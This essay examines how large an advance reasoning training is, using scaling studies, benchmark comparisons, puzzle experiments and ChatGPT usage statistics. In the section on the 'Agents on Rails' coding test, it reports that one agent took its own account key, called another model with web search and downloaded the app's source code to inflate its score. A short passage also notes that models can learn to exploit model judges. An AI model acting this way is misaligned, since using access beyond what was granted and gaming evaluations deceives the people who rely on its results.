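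Epoch AI had allowed for this outcome, writing that reasoning models might keep improving quickly if most of their progress had come from better data and methods rather than compute. Kaplan's account supports that explanation. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best available, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total. Even with no pretraining, their reasoning training could have used at most about 170 times as much compute as R1's. Kaplan does not say how much of the algorithmic progress was in reasoning training, and still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for research.

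Khatri and colleagues (October 2025) gave another reason to expect limits. They found that during a reinforcement learning run, a model's score R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, so further training adds almost nothing.

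However, the ceiling applies to one model trained with one method. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes of method raised it, though many only helped the model approach it sooner, and that a larger model levelled off higher. Developers could therefore keep making progress as individual runs levelled off, by improving the base model as well as the reinforcement learning. Successive improvements of this kind can look like one steady trend, so the steady pace up to late 2026 is consistent with every individual run having levelled off. We can't tell from it how much longer developers can keep finding such improvements.

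## Which tasks gain from reasoning and which do not

Most of the evidence for a faster pace comes from mathematics, science and programming. The transformer had a much broader effect because it lowered the error in predicting text of every kind, which improved translation, summaries, conversation and nearly everything else people did with language models. Reasoning training rewards correct answers to certain kinds of question, and what a model learns from them may not help it write a letter or describe a photograph.

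### Written steps before reasoning training

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), released in the month that OpenAI announced o1, examined where written reasoning steps had helped. Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts for an immediate answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, the steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

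"To CoT or not to CoT?" reports tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning step by step raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but added almost nothing on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad exam covering many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

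Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on. One example is multiplying 12 by 4. A non-symbolic problem is where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (presumably at a waterfall). They also split symbolic problems into planning, such as turning a story into equations, and execution, such as solving the equations. The written steps mainly helped with execution, as one would expect from the theory of single-pass limits. Giving the model's equations to an ordinary solver program worked even better than having the model write out the steps.

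These models had little or no reasoning training, so the study can't show what such training adds. If anything, the comparison favors writing out steps, because that takes more computation than answering at once. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give the direct method the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

### Pairs of models with and without reasoning

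A year later, Epoch AI reported much broader gains. Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch's collection that had scores for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. On most of the others, the reasoning models scored more than 5 points higher.

The gain varied a great deal, even within mathematics and science. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking budget, the compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA diamond. Scores hardly changed on Lech Mazur's Writing, which tests creative fiction, or on GeoBench, where a model guesses the latitude and longitude of a photograph.

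Ho and Berg suggest that these tasks are harder to train for. A program can mark a contest answer instantly, but it can't easily tell whether a story is engaging, and companies had put less effort into identifying where photographs were taken than into mathematics. They acknowledge exceptions to the pattern. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, o1 and even o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, which has a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute.

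This result probably differs from the 2024 study's both because reasoning training has extended the benefit of written steps to new kinds of task and because Epoch AI's benchmarks contain far more mathematics, science and code than the tasks in those 110 papers.

### Why benchmarks flatter reasoning

Benchmarks and reasoning training both need questions whose answers a program can mark easily and without dispute. Such tasks are therefore more likely both to appear in benchmarks and to improve with reasoning training, so the average gain across benchmarks overstates the average gain across everything people might ask.

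Sprague and colleagues' figures give a feel for how large this effect could be. Steps raised the average score by 11.4 points on the three kinds of task that gained most and by 0.7 points elsewhere. If the first kind makes up a share w of some collection of tasks, the average gain is

$$\bar g = 11.4\,w + 0.7\,(1-w)$$

The same model gains 9.3 points from reasoning on a collection of tasks that is 80% mathematics, logic and symbols, but only 2.8 points on one that is 20%. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely quoted test of expert knowledge, is 41% mathematics, and much of the rest is physics, biology and computer science. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* warns that its scores are therefore almost no help in choosing a model for writing or customer service.

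Ho and Berg raise this problem but still find the breadth impressive, because many earlier improvements made after pretraining worked only on a narrow set of tasks. That comparison is fair, but the transformer is a harder standard. It can be trained to predict the next token in any text, whether or not anyone can mark the text right or wrong.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Even on tasks with checkable answers, reasoning does not help at every level of difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested this with four puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involve swapping rows of checkers, taking pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

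"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, even with extra attempts.

In its chains of thought, Claude often found the solution to easy puzzles early and then explored wrong ones, while on medium puzzles it found the solution late. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote more at first, but they began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even with plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference to where the collapse came.

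Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities and might face a fundamental barrier. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus according to its acknowledgments, disputes this. It argues that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out very long answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a puzzle's solution is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

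The objection about length deserves some arithmetic. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk doubles the answer. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability

$$P=p^{\,2^n-1}$$

and a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. The table assumes that writing one move takes ten tokens.

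| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the answer | Success if each move is 99.9% reliable | Success if each move is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | practically 0 |

On this assumption, the answer alone exceeds 64,000 tokens at 13 disks, so no model could pass, however well it reasoned. But models started failing at about 8 disks, where the answer fits easily. A constant error rate per move doesn't quite explain the results either. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks, and a 95% success rate there would imply about 66% with 8, yet hardly any of the 8-disk solutions in its chains of thought were right. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it made more than 100 correct moves with 10.

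Some of the puzzles were indeed unsolvable, but that doesn't explain all the failures. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all but the smallest river puzzles. No sequence of crossings works with that boat for six or more pairs, so failures at those sizes don't count against a model. But Claude also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of larger river puzzles are rare on the web.

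The replies therefore weaken the claim of a fundamental barrier more than they weaken the finding of three ranges of difficulty. A few lines of code can print the moves for any number of disks, so a model allowed to write and run a program need not work out thousands of moves one by one. Shojaee and colleagues also acknowledge that their puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning. Reasoning helped most on problems of medium difficulty, which were too hard for a quick answer but still within the model's ability, and this finding is more useful for judging the size of the advance. The tasks in that range change as models improve.

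### Research mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, the range now extends to research-level problems such as those in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set with known answers. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro solved 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for that model, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

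The later scores come from a revised set of Tier 4 problems. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI's June 2026 revision left 43 problems and made two of them public, so 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private ones. A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign that this had helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

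AI systems have also solved problems that no person had solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

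Lean matters for the question of breadth because it makes it possible to check proofs automatically. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to mark them. Epoch AI now has a benchmark made entirely of unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced it with 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a fixed budget.

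These results do not isolate the effect of reasoning training. The models that scored 13% and 97.6% were both reasoning models, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining and alignment as well as reinforcement learning. But the results make it very hard to argue that reasoning models had hit a fundamental barrier in 2025.

### One model at two settings

Comparing the same model with more and less reasoning removes most of these complications, but it measures only the value of longer thinking, not the value of reasoning training.

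*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a LessWrong post, gives scores for GPT-6 Astra when it must answer without writing any reasoning. The next table compares two of these scores with OpenAI's best results at any level of effort. The set-ups differ, so the gaps are approximate.

| Test | No written reasoning | OpenAI's best result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA diamond | 89% | 96.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 55% | 95.0% |

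GPQA diamond was one of the tests behind the tenfold estimate for the first reasoning models. By 2026 a model could answer almost nine in ten of its questions straight away. Longer thinking still seems to remove nearly two-thirds of the errors, but there are few to remove. Reasoning still helps enormously on the ARC puzzles, where the solver has to form a rule and test it against several examples. Without written reasoning, the model solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems but only 31% of sudokus, in which each number depends on many others.

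Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) tested practical programming in *Agents on Rails* by giving AI agents 20 feature requests for an application called Fizzy. They ran most of the models once at their default effort and again at the highest setting they tried.

| Model | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27% |
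| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 32% |
| Grok 4.6 | 15% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 23% |

Across the models, the extra effort raised the bill from about $2,250 to $4,100 and roughly doubled the running time. OpenAI's models gained much more than the others. One likely reason is that companies choose different default reasoning settings, and a model that already reasons at length by default has less to gain from the top setting. Differences of a few points mean little because there were only 20 requests.

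Scores on such tests can be misleading. At maximum effort, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash solved 37%, which would have put it second. Kryukov and colleagues then found that it had obtained the key to its own paid account, used the key to call another model with web search, and downloaded Fizzy's source code. Once that access was blocked, it solved 17%.

Keeping a model's reasoning can matter as much as producing it. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000, when the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions. The effect was much the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. One would expect a large effect on these games because a player has to remember what earlier moves revealed.

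### Pictures

Longer thinking helps much less when the hard part of a task is seeing the image correctly. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions all right only 89% of the time.

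Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved scores on visual questions far less than on text and symbols. The 73% partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, which removed kinds of question that models already handled well. The result about extra reasoning is more informative because it compares the benefit across different kinds of question.

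The probable explanation is that a chain of thought works on what the network has already extracted from the picture. If the network missed the steam above one mug, more reasoning won't recover it unless the model can zoom in and look again.

Even letting models re-examine an image has mixed results. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models tools for inspecting scientific images and ran each of 161 tasks three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, 60% and 59%, though Claude used 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't prove that more inspection is useless. But models often gave wrong answers after examining an image at length. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions on tasks ranging from reading text to following moving objects, also found that models were consistently weak at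 seeing things people see easily.

Vision is improving by means other than longer reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 on a test of transcribing printed string quartets, up from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model finds items on a computer screen, accuracy without tools rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. Both tasks have checkable answers, so a developer can train for them directly. Reinforcement learning may well have contributed, but if so, the model would have learned to see better rather than to think longer about what it saw.

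### Medicine, office work and writing

Whole systems have made uneven progress on professional work. These are more of OpenAI's figures for the same two models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, professional tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| HealthBench Professional, medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% |

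Gains are smaller in design and medicine, where quality is more a matter of judgement. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 grade the answers for HealthBench Professional. The contrast is what one would expect if training works best where answers are easy to check, but four tests can't establish a pattern, and points on different tests aren't equivalent.

High benchmark scores don't yet guarantee good office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day ARC Prize published its results, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by the model but still expected it to do best in fields where answers can be verified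 and to run into many problems with open-ended tasks.

The evidence on writing is older. In 2024, people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some ordinary language tasks, and scores on the fiction benchmark barely changed in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 improved greatly on open-ended requests, but the gain came from the later stages of its training, not from the reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

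Developers have been trying to extend the rewards used in training to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's work on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs, involved general techniques for such tasks. Training requires judging millions of answers, too many for people to read, so the judge is usually another model. DeepSeek avoided such judges, which a model can learn to exploit, when training R1 on mathematics and code, but essays and advice have no answer key to use instead.

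## How many people use reasoning modes, and what that shows

Advice and writing make up about half of what people ask ChatGPT for, so many of its users may have little need for a reasoning mode. The early figures fit that expectation. In the summer of 2025, almost a year after o1-preview came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day, while all of them used a transformer. This difference doesn't by itself show that reasoning training was by far the smaller advance, because some of people's reasons for not using a reasoning model had nothing to do with how much it helps.

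### The router comes and goes

At first, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one from a menu. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that made this choice for them. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models went back to around 2018. He added that GPT-4 might have had a router too, since outsiders can't see how OpenAI's systems work.

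On 10 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was struck by how few people had previously used the menu to switch from GPT-4o to a reasoning model.

Some users disliked the router, and OpenAI soon let people override it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that the new settings arrived along with the return of GPT-4o. Altman expected that "most users will want Auto", which left the choice to the router. The Decoder was less hopeful, and pointed out that users had to step in whenever the router chose badly, which could be more complicated than using the old menu.

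On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, a $5 plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, this affected hundreds of millions of people, who now got their answers by default from GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Wired reported that the router had hurt daily use of ChatGPT because people disliked waiting. That is believable, but OpenAI may also have wanted to save money. It stood to save a lot, because reasoning makes each answer more expensive and free users pay nothing. No public figures show how far daily use fell.

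In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users another way to ask for reasoning by adding the Think button. It also removed their limit on text chats but kept the limits on uploads and images. These changes came about a week after it moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Reasoning again depended on the user asking for it, as it had before GPT-5, but a single button is much easier to understand than a list of model names.

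OpenAI seems to have published no figures since Altman's on the share of ordinary users who use reasoning modes. Its regular release on how people use ChatGPT, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers topics, plans, countries and age groups, but not reasoning modes.

A new figure would also be hard to compare with the old ones. In 2025, "using a reasoning model" meant getting an answer from a separate model. OpenAI's Japanese announcement *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026) explains that since August 2026, one model has given Plus and Pro subscribers both instant and reasoned answers. Even subscribers who never move the slider from Instant are therefore using a reasoning model. Interpreting a new share would require knowing which setting people used or how much the model wrote before it answered.

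### What a daily share counts

Altman's figures count people, and each person counts once a day, however many messages they send. The share of messages that got reasoning could have been much lower. Suppose every user sends n messages a day and each message has the same chance q of going to a reasoning model. The share of users who get reasoning at least once is then

$$S=1-(1-q)^n$$

and solving for q gives

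$$q=1-(1-S)^{1/n}$$

Applied to the two shares that Altman reported after the router's launch, with invented numbers of messages, this gives:

| Messages per user per day | Share of messages with reasoning, free users | Share of messages with reasoning, Plus users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 24% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Users certainly differ. Those who use reasoning models probably do so repeatedly, and they may send more messages than others. If a few enthusiasts sent a large part of all messages and used reasoning for most of them, the share of messages that use reasoning could even be higher than the share of users who do.

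A daily figure also doesn't show whether reasoning models have a small group of regular users or a large group of occasional ones. If every free user needed a reasoning model one day in fourteen, about 7% would use one on any given day. The figure would be the same if 7% used one every day and the rest never did, but then reasoning would be a specialist's tool rather than something almost everyone found useful now and then. The figure of under 1% is ambiguous in the same way, though it does mean that the average free user used a reasoning model on fewer than one day in a hundred.

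The 7% figure also doesn't measure how many people wanted reasoning, since the router could choose it for them. Altman gave the figures within days of a heavily publicised launch, when many people were trying the new model, so the share may have changed later. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. OpenAI says a billion people now use it every week. If only a tenth of them used the free plan on a given day, 7% of that group would be seven million.

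### Business customers

Newer figures for businesses count requests. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, studies how business customers use the company's large reasoning models. The sample covered ChatGPT Business, which is self-service, and ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy by contract. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user, doubling about every four months, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

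The published summaries give growth rates but no share. One can still work out a limit. If large reasoning models received a share s of all requests in April, their share in November was

$$s_{\text{Nov}}=\frac{3.5\,s}{1.4}=2.5\,s$$

A share can't exceed 100%, so s was at most 40%, or about 42% allowing for rounding in both growth figures. This means that in the spring of 2026, most requests from OpenAI's business customers still did not go to a large reasoning model.

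The same two numbers also show what must have happened to the other requests:

| Share in April | Share in November | Requests per user to all other models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | up 17% |
| 20% | 50% | down 13% |
| 30% | 75% | down 50% |
| 40% | 100% | down 100% |

If the April share was above 16%, people were both adding reasoning requests and sending fewer requests to other models. Newsroom America reports that the average user in a research department sends 1.18 times as large a share of messages to reasoning models as the average business user. Since the researchers' share can't be above 100%, the average business user's can't be above 85%. If that limit held in November, and if the average over users was close to the share of all requests, the April share was at most 34%.

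The study leaves out small models even when they reason, so the true share of requests that got some reasoning was probably higher. But the study may also overcount, because a large reasoning model may answer with very little thinking. A business user who asks for a quick reply presumably counts the same as one who lets the model work for ten minutes. Requests would also move to a new model without anyone choosing it if that model became the default. This could have happened several times, since GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 were all released during the period.

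Users in engineering, IT and other technical fields used the large models more than those in administration and sales, as one would expect if people use reasoning where it helps most. But users in research departments used them only slightly more than average. If the average business user sent half of their messages to large reasoning models, the average user in a research department sent 59%. Either these models are useful for a wide range of office work, or something else, such as a default setting, determines much of their use.

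Mokski and Sarkar tested the link with usefulness more directly with GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional tasks. The share of a department's requests that went to large reasoning models tended to grow faster if GPT-5.6 had improved more on that department's tasks. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, which means that differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With so few departments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the link could be due to chance. Mokski and Sarkar conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast use but leave out other influences on it.

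### Developers and tokens

Outside ChatGPT, people get much of the reasoning they pay for through other companies' products. A developer sends requests to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and usually decides how much the model should reason. The person using the product may never see a setting for this. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) reported that the average organization was using 320 times as many reasoning tokens through the API as a year earlier. Over the same period, ChatGPT messages from business customers grew eightfold.

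The 320-fold increase is less impressive than it looks. A year earlier, o1-preview had been out for only about three months, so almost any real use would have been a large multiple of the starting amount. The figure also combines the number of requests with their length, so an organization that sent 20 times as many requests, each with 16 times as many reasoning tokens, would show the same growth. It is good evidence that businesses were paying for much more reasoning, but it doesn't show how many people benefited or how many of their tasks required it.

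Token counts give long jobs much more weight than counts of users or messages do. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex, the company's programming agent, accounted for 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers used in Codex and ChatGPT together in June 2026. If a typical Codex job took 50 times as many tokens as a ChatGPT reply, only about 3% of all the jobs and replies would have come from Codex. Token counts are therefore better for finding out what the computers are doing, but estimating how many people's lives are affected is better done by counting users.

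*OpenAI boasts enterprise win days after internal 'code red' on Google threat*, a press article about the December 2025 report, mentions that even some very active users of ChatGPT Enterprise were not using advanced tools such as reasoning, data analysis and search. Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive, attributed this to the change of mindset the tools require and the work of connecting them to a company's data. Without a figure for how many users this describes, it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But it suggests that price isn't the only thing keeping people from reasoning modes, because these users' employers had already paid.

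### What people ask ChatGPT for

Perhaps most people don't ask questions that need reasoning. The best evidence is OpenAI's Signals data, for which a language model sorts a million messages from adults with personal accounts into topics each month. Writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Practical guidance has been the largest topic since March 2025 and reached 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). About one message in five seeks information, roughly as many as ask for writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Help with programming fell to 4.6%.

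Guidance, writing and looking things up therefore make up about 70% of the total. Reasoning has shown its largest gains mostly on other tasks. Based on the average gains Sprague and colleagues found in 2024, writing out steps would raise the average score on consumer requests by 1.2 points if 5% of requests were mathematics, logic or symbolic tasks, and by 2.3 points if 15% were, differences that few people would notice in daily use.

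This estimate is probably too low for current models, since reasoning training extended the benefit to more kinds of task. It also assumes that a request's difficulty can be judged from its topic. Someone who asks for practical guidance may want a recipe or help choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage, which involves arithmetic and several conditions that have to hold at once. OpenAI also found that Americans who use ChatGPT for work use it most often to make decisions, in about one request in five. A few minutes' thought might well improve those decisions, even though no program can mark them right or wrong.

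The sample misses many of the people who would gain most. It excludes Codex, so the fall in programming requests may partly mean that programmers moved to a better tool. It also excludes business accounts, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. It covers only adults, so it leaves out most schoolchildren and a lot of mathematics homework. The classification of requests is also uncertain. An earlier paper by Chatterji and colleagues found that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% between June 2024 and June 2025. In the revised data, it rose much more slowly, from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026.

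The differences between plans fit the idea that need explains part of the pattern. About three-quarters of requests on the Free plan and 57.6% on the Go plan were unrelated to work. These are the two plans that lost the router. They are also the two that now show advertising, which gives OpenAI a reason to care how often people come back. Plus subscribers, who used reasoning models more than three times as often as free users in August 2025, may have had harder questions. But people who pay for a product are also more likely to learn what it can do, so the comparison doesn't separate need from knowledge.

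### When waiting is worth it

A user who turns on a reasoning mode gives up some time in exchange for a better chance of a good answer. Let Δp be the increase in that chance, V the time that a good answer saves compared with a bad one, and T the extra wait. Reasoning is worth it when

$$\Delta p\cdot V>T,\qquad\text{or}\qquad V>\frac{T}{\Delta p}$$

The smaller the improvement, the more a good answer has to be worth. Here are some invented cases:

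| Chance of a good answer, fast and with reasoning | Extra wait | A good answer must save at least |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 97% | 30 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 90% and 95% | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| 30% and 80% | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| 30% and 80% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

A synonym or a quick dinner idea is rarely worth a 20-minute wait, but a fix for a spreadsheet formula that keeps failing can be well worth it. Low use of reasoning modes can therefore be sensible even if they help enormously on hard problems, provided most people seldom have such problems. As default models improve, they answer more of any fixed set of questions well enough, which weakens the case for waiting.

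The formula may also help explain why use has grown so quickly at work. It counts every minute of waiting as lost, which is about right for someone watching a chat window. But an agent such as Codex works through a long job while its user does something else, so the user loses much less time, and even an hour of reasoning may be acceptable.

The Decoder disagrees with the impatient users Wired described. It argues that people have learned to expect faster products to be better, that the opposite is often true with AI, and that OpenAI should have educated its users instead of removing the router. I think this is half right. The users' impatience was reasonable for most everyday questions, but the formula assumes that they know Δp, and often they can't. A fast model can give a fluent wrong answer about a tax rule, and the person who asked may never find out. People who don't see the errors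 will undervalue reasoning that removes them, so their choices are poor evidence of how much it would have helped.

There is also good evidence that many people didn't know they could choose a reasoning model or didn't bother to. The share of free users who used one rose at least sevenfold in the few days after GPT-5 came out, and their questions can hardly have changed much in that time. The earlier figure of under 1% must have owed a lot to the menu. Some of the increase may have come from people trying out a new product, and the router's decision to use reasoning doesn't prove that the answer was better for it. But the old figure still isn't a good measure of how many people had questions hard enough to need a reasoning model.

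Simpler controls may not solve this. In its coverage of the August 2026 slider, The Decoder said users had largely ignored the old model switcher and doubted that more settings would help them use AI better. It argued that choosing the right model had probably mattered far more than choosing among five levels of reasoning. An OpenAI developer had to explain which level suited which kind of task. Users struggle to choose well when they can't tell how hard their question is for a model, which often differs from how hard it would be for a person.

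The router's arrival suggests that people didn't know about reasoning modes or didn't bother to select them. Its removal suggests that people were impatient, and the data on topics suggest that they didn't need reasoning. All three probably played a part, but published data don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI could find out by answering a random sample of consumer messages with and without reasoning, then asking people, without telling them which answer was which, whether the slower one was worth the wait.

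### From use to importance

Suppose we knew that only 7% of people used a reasoning mode on a normal day in 2026. Someone could argue that the advance was therefore not very large, because people adopt really large improvements when they are offered them. The comparison with the transformer makes this argument seem convincing, because every ChatGPT user depends on the transformer with every message.

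But users never had to switch the transformer on. OpenAI built it into ChatGPT and offered no version without it. Two years after Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, ChatGPT did not exist, and hardly anyone outside research and engineering had deliberately chosen to use a transformer. Counting the people who had would have made it look unimportant when it was as old as reasoning training is now.

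A fair comparison would count everyone who uses a model that has had reasoning training, whether or not it writes a long chain of thought. That includes every Plus and Pro subscriber who chats with GPT-6 Sol. People who used a fast model such as DeepSeek-V3 also got some of the benefit of reasoning training through distillation, without using a reasoning mode.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large this unseen benefit is. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the outgoing default, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the old model made an error in 10 answers out of 100, Luna would do so in about 4 and Sol in about 3. Reasoning might seem unnecessary for everyday questions like these, and free users got the improvement because OpenAI changed their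 default model. Some of it may come from reasoning training, but it could equally come from better pretraining or from work aimed at factual errors.

Counting uses also gives every use equal weight, even though some are far more valuable than others. Suppose reasoning would save an hour on each of three hard requests and a minute on each of 97 others. The three hard requests would account for 65% of the time saved. People who don't use reasoning modes can also benefit from them. If a programmer uses a reasoning model to fix a fault in a banking app, the bank's customers benefit, but usage figures count only the programmer.

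Use still matters. Unlike the transformer, an advance that helps only when people recognise a hard question, find the right setting and accept a delay will do little for most of them, however well it performs on a test. Low use is a fair objection to the claim that reasoning modes changed everyday computing as much as the transformer did. It has very little bearing on Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate, which doesn't depend on how many people turn the mode on.

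### Does low use explain what the public thinks of AI?

Altman's figures also suggest why many people seem to think AI has improved less than specialists think it has. Most people judge AI by the free version of ChatGPT. Between September 2024 and August 2025, reasoning models improved greatly at mathematics, science and programming, but on a typical day more than 99% of free users didn't use one. They were mostly talking to GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so someone who concluded in mid-2025 that chatbots had barely changed in a year would have been describing their own experience fairly accurately.

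This is a plausible account of that one year, and Willison's reaction to the figures shows that even a close observer of the field had not realised how few people used the better models. The account explains less about the period since. GPT-5 sent more people to reasoning models for four months, and the default models that followed also improved. By late 2026, a free user who never pressed Think was using GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI says is far more accurate on practical questions than the default it replaced.

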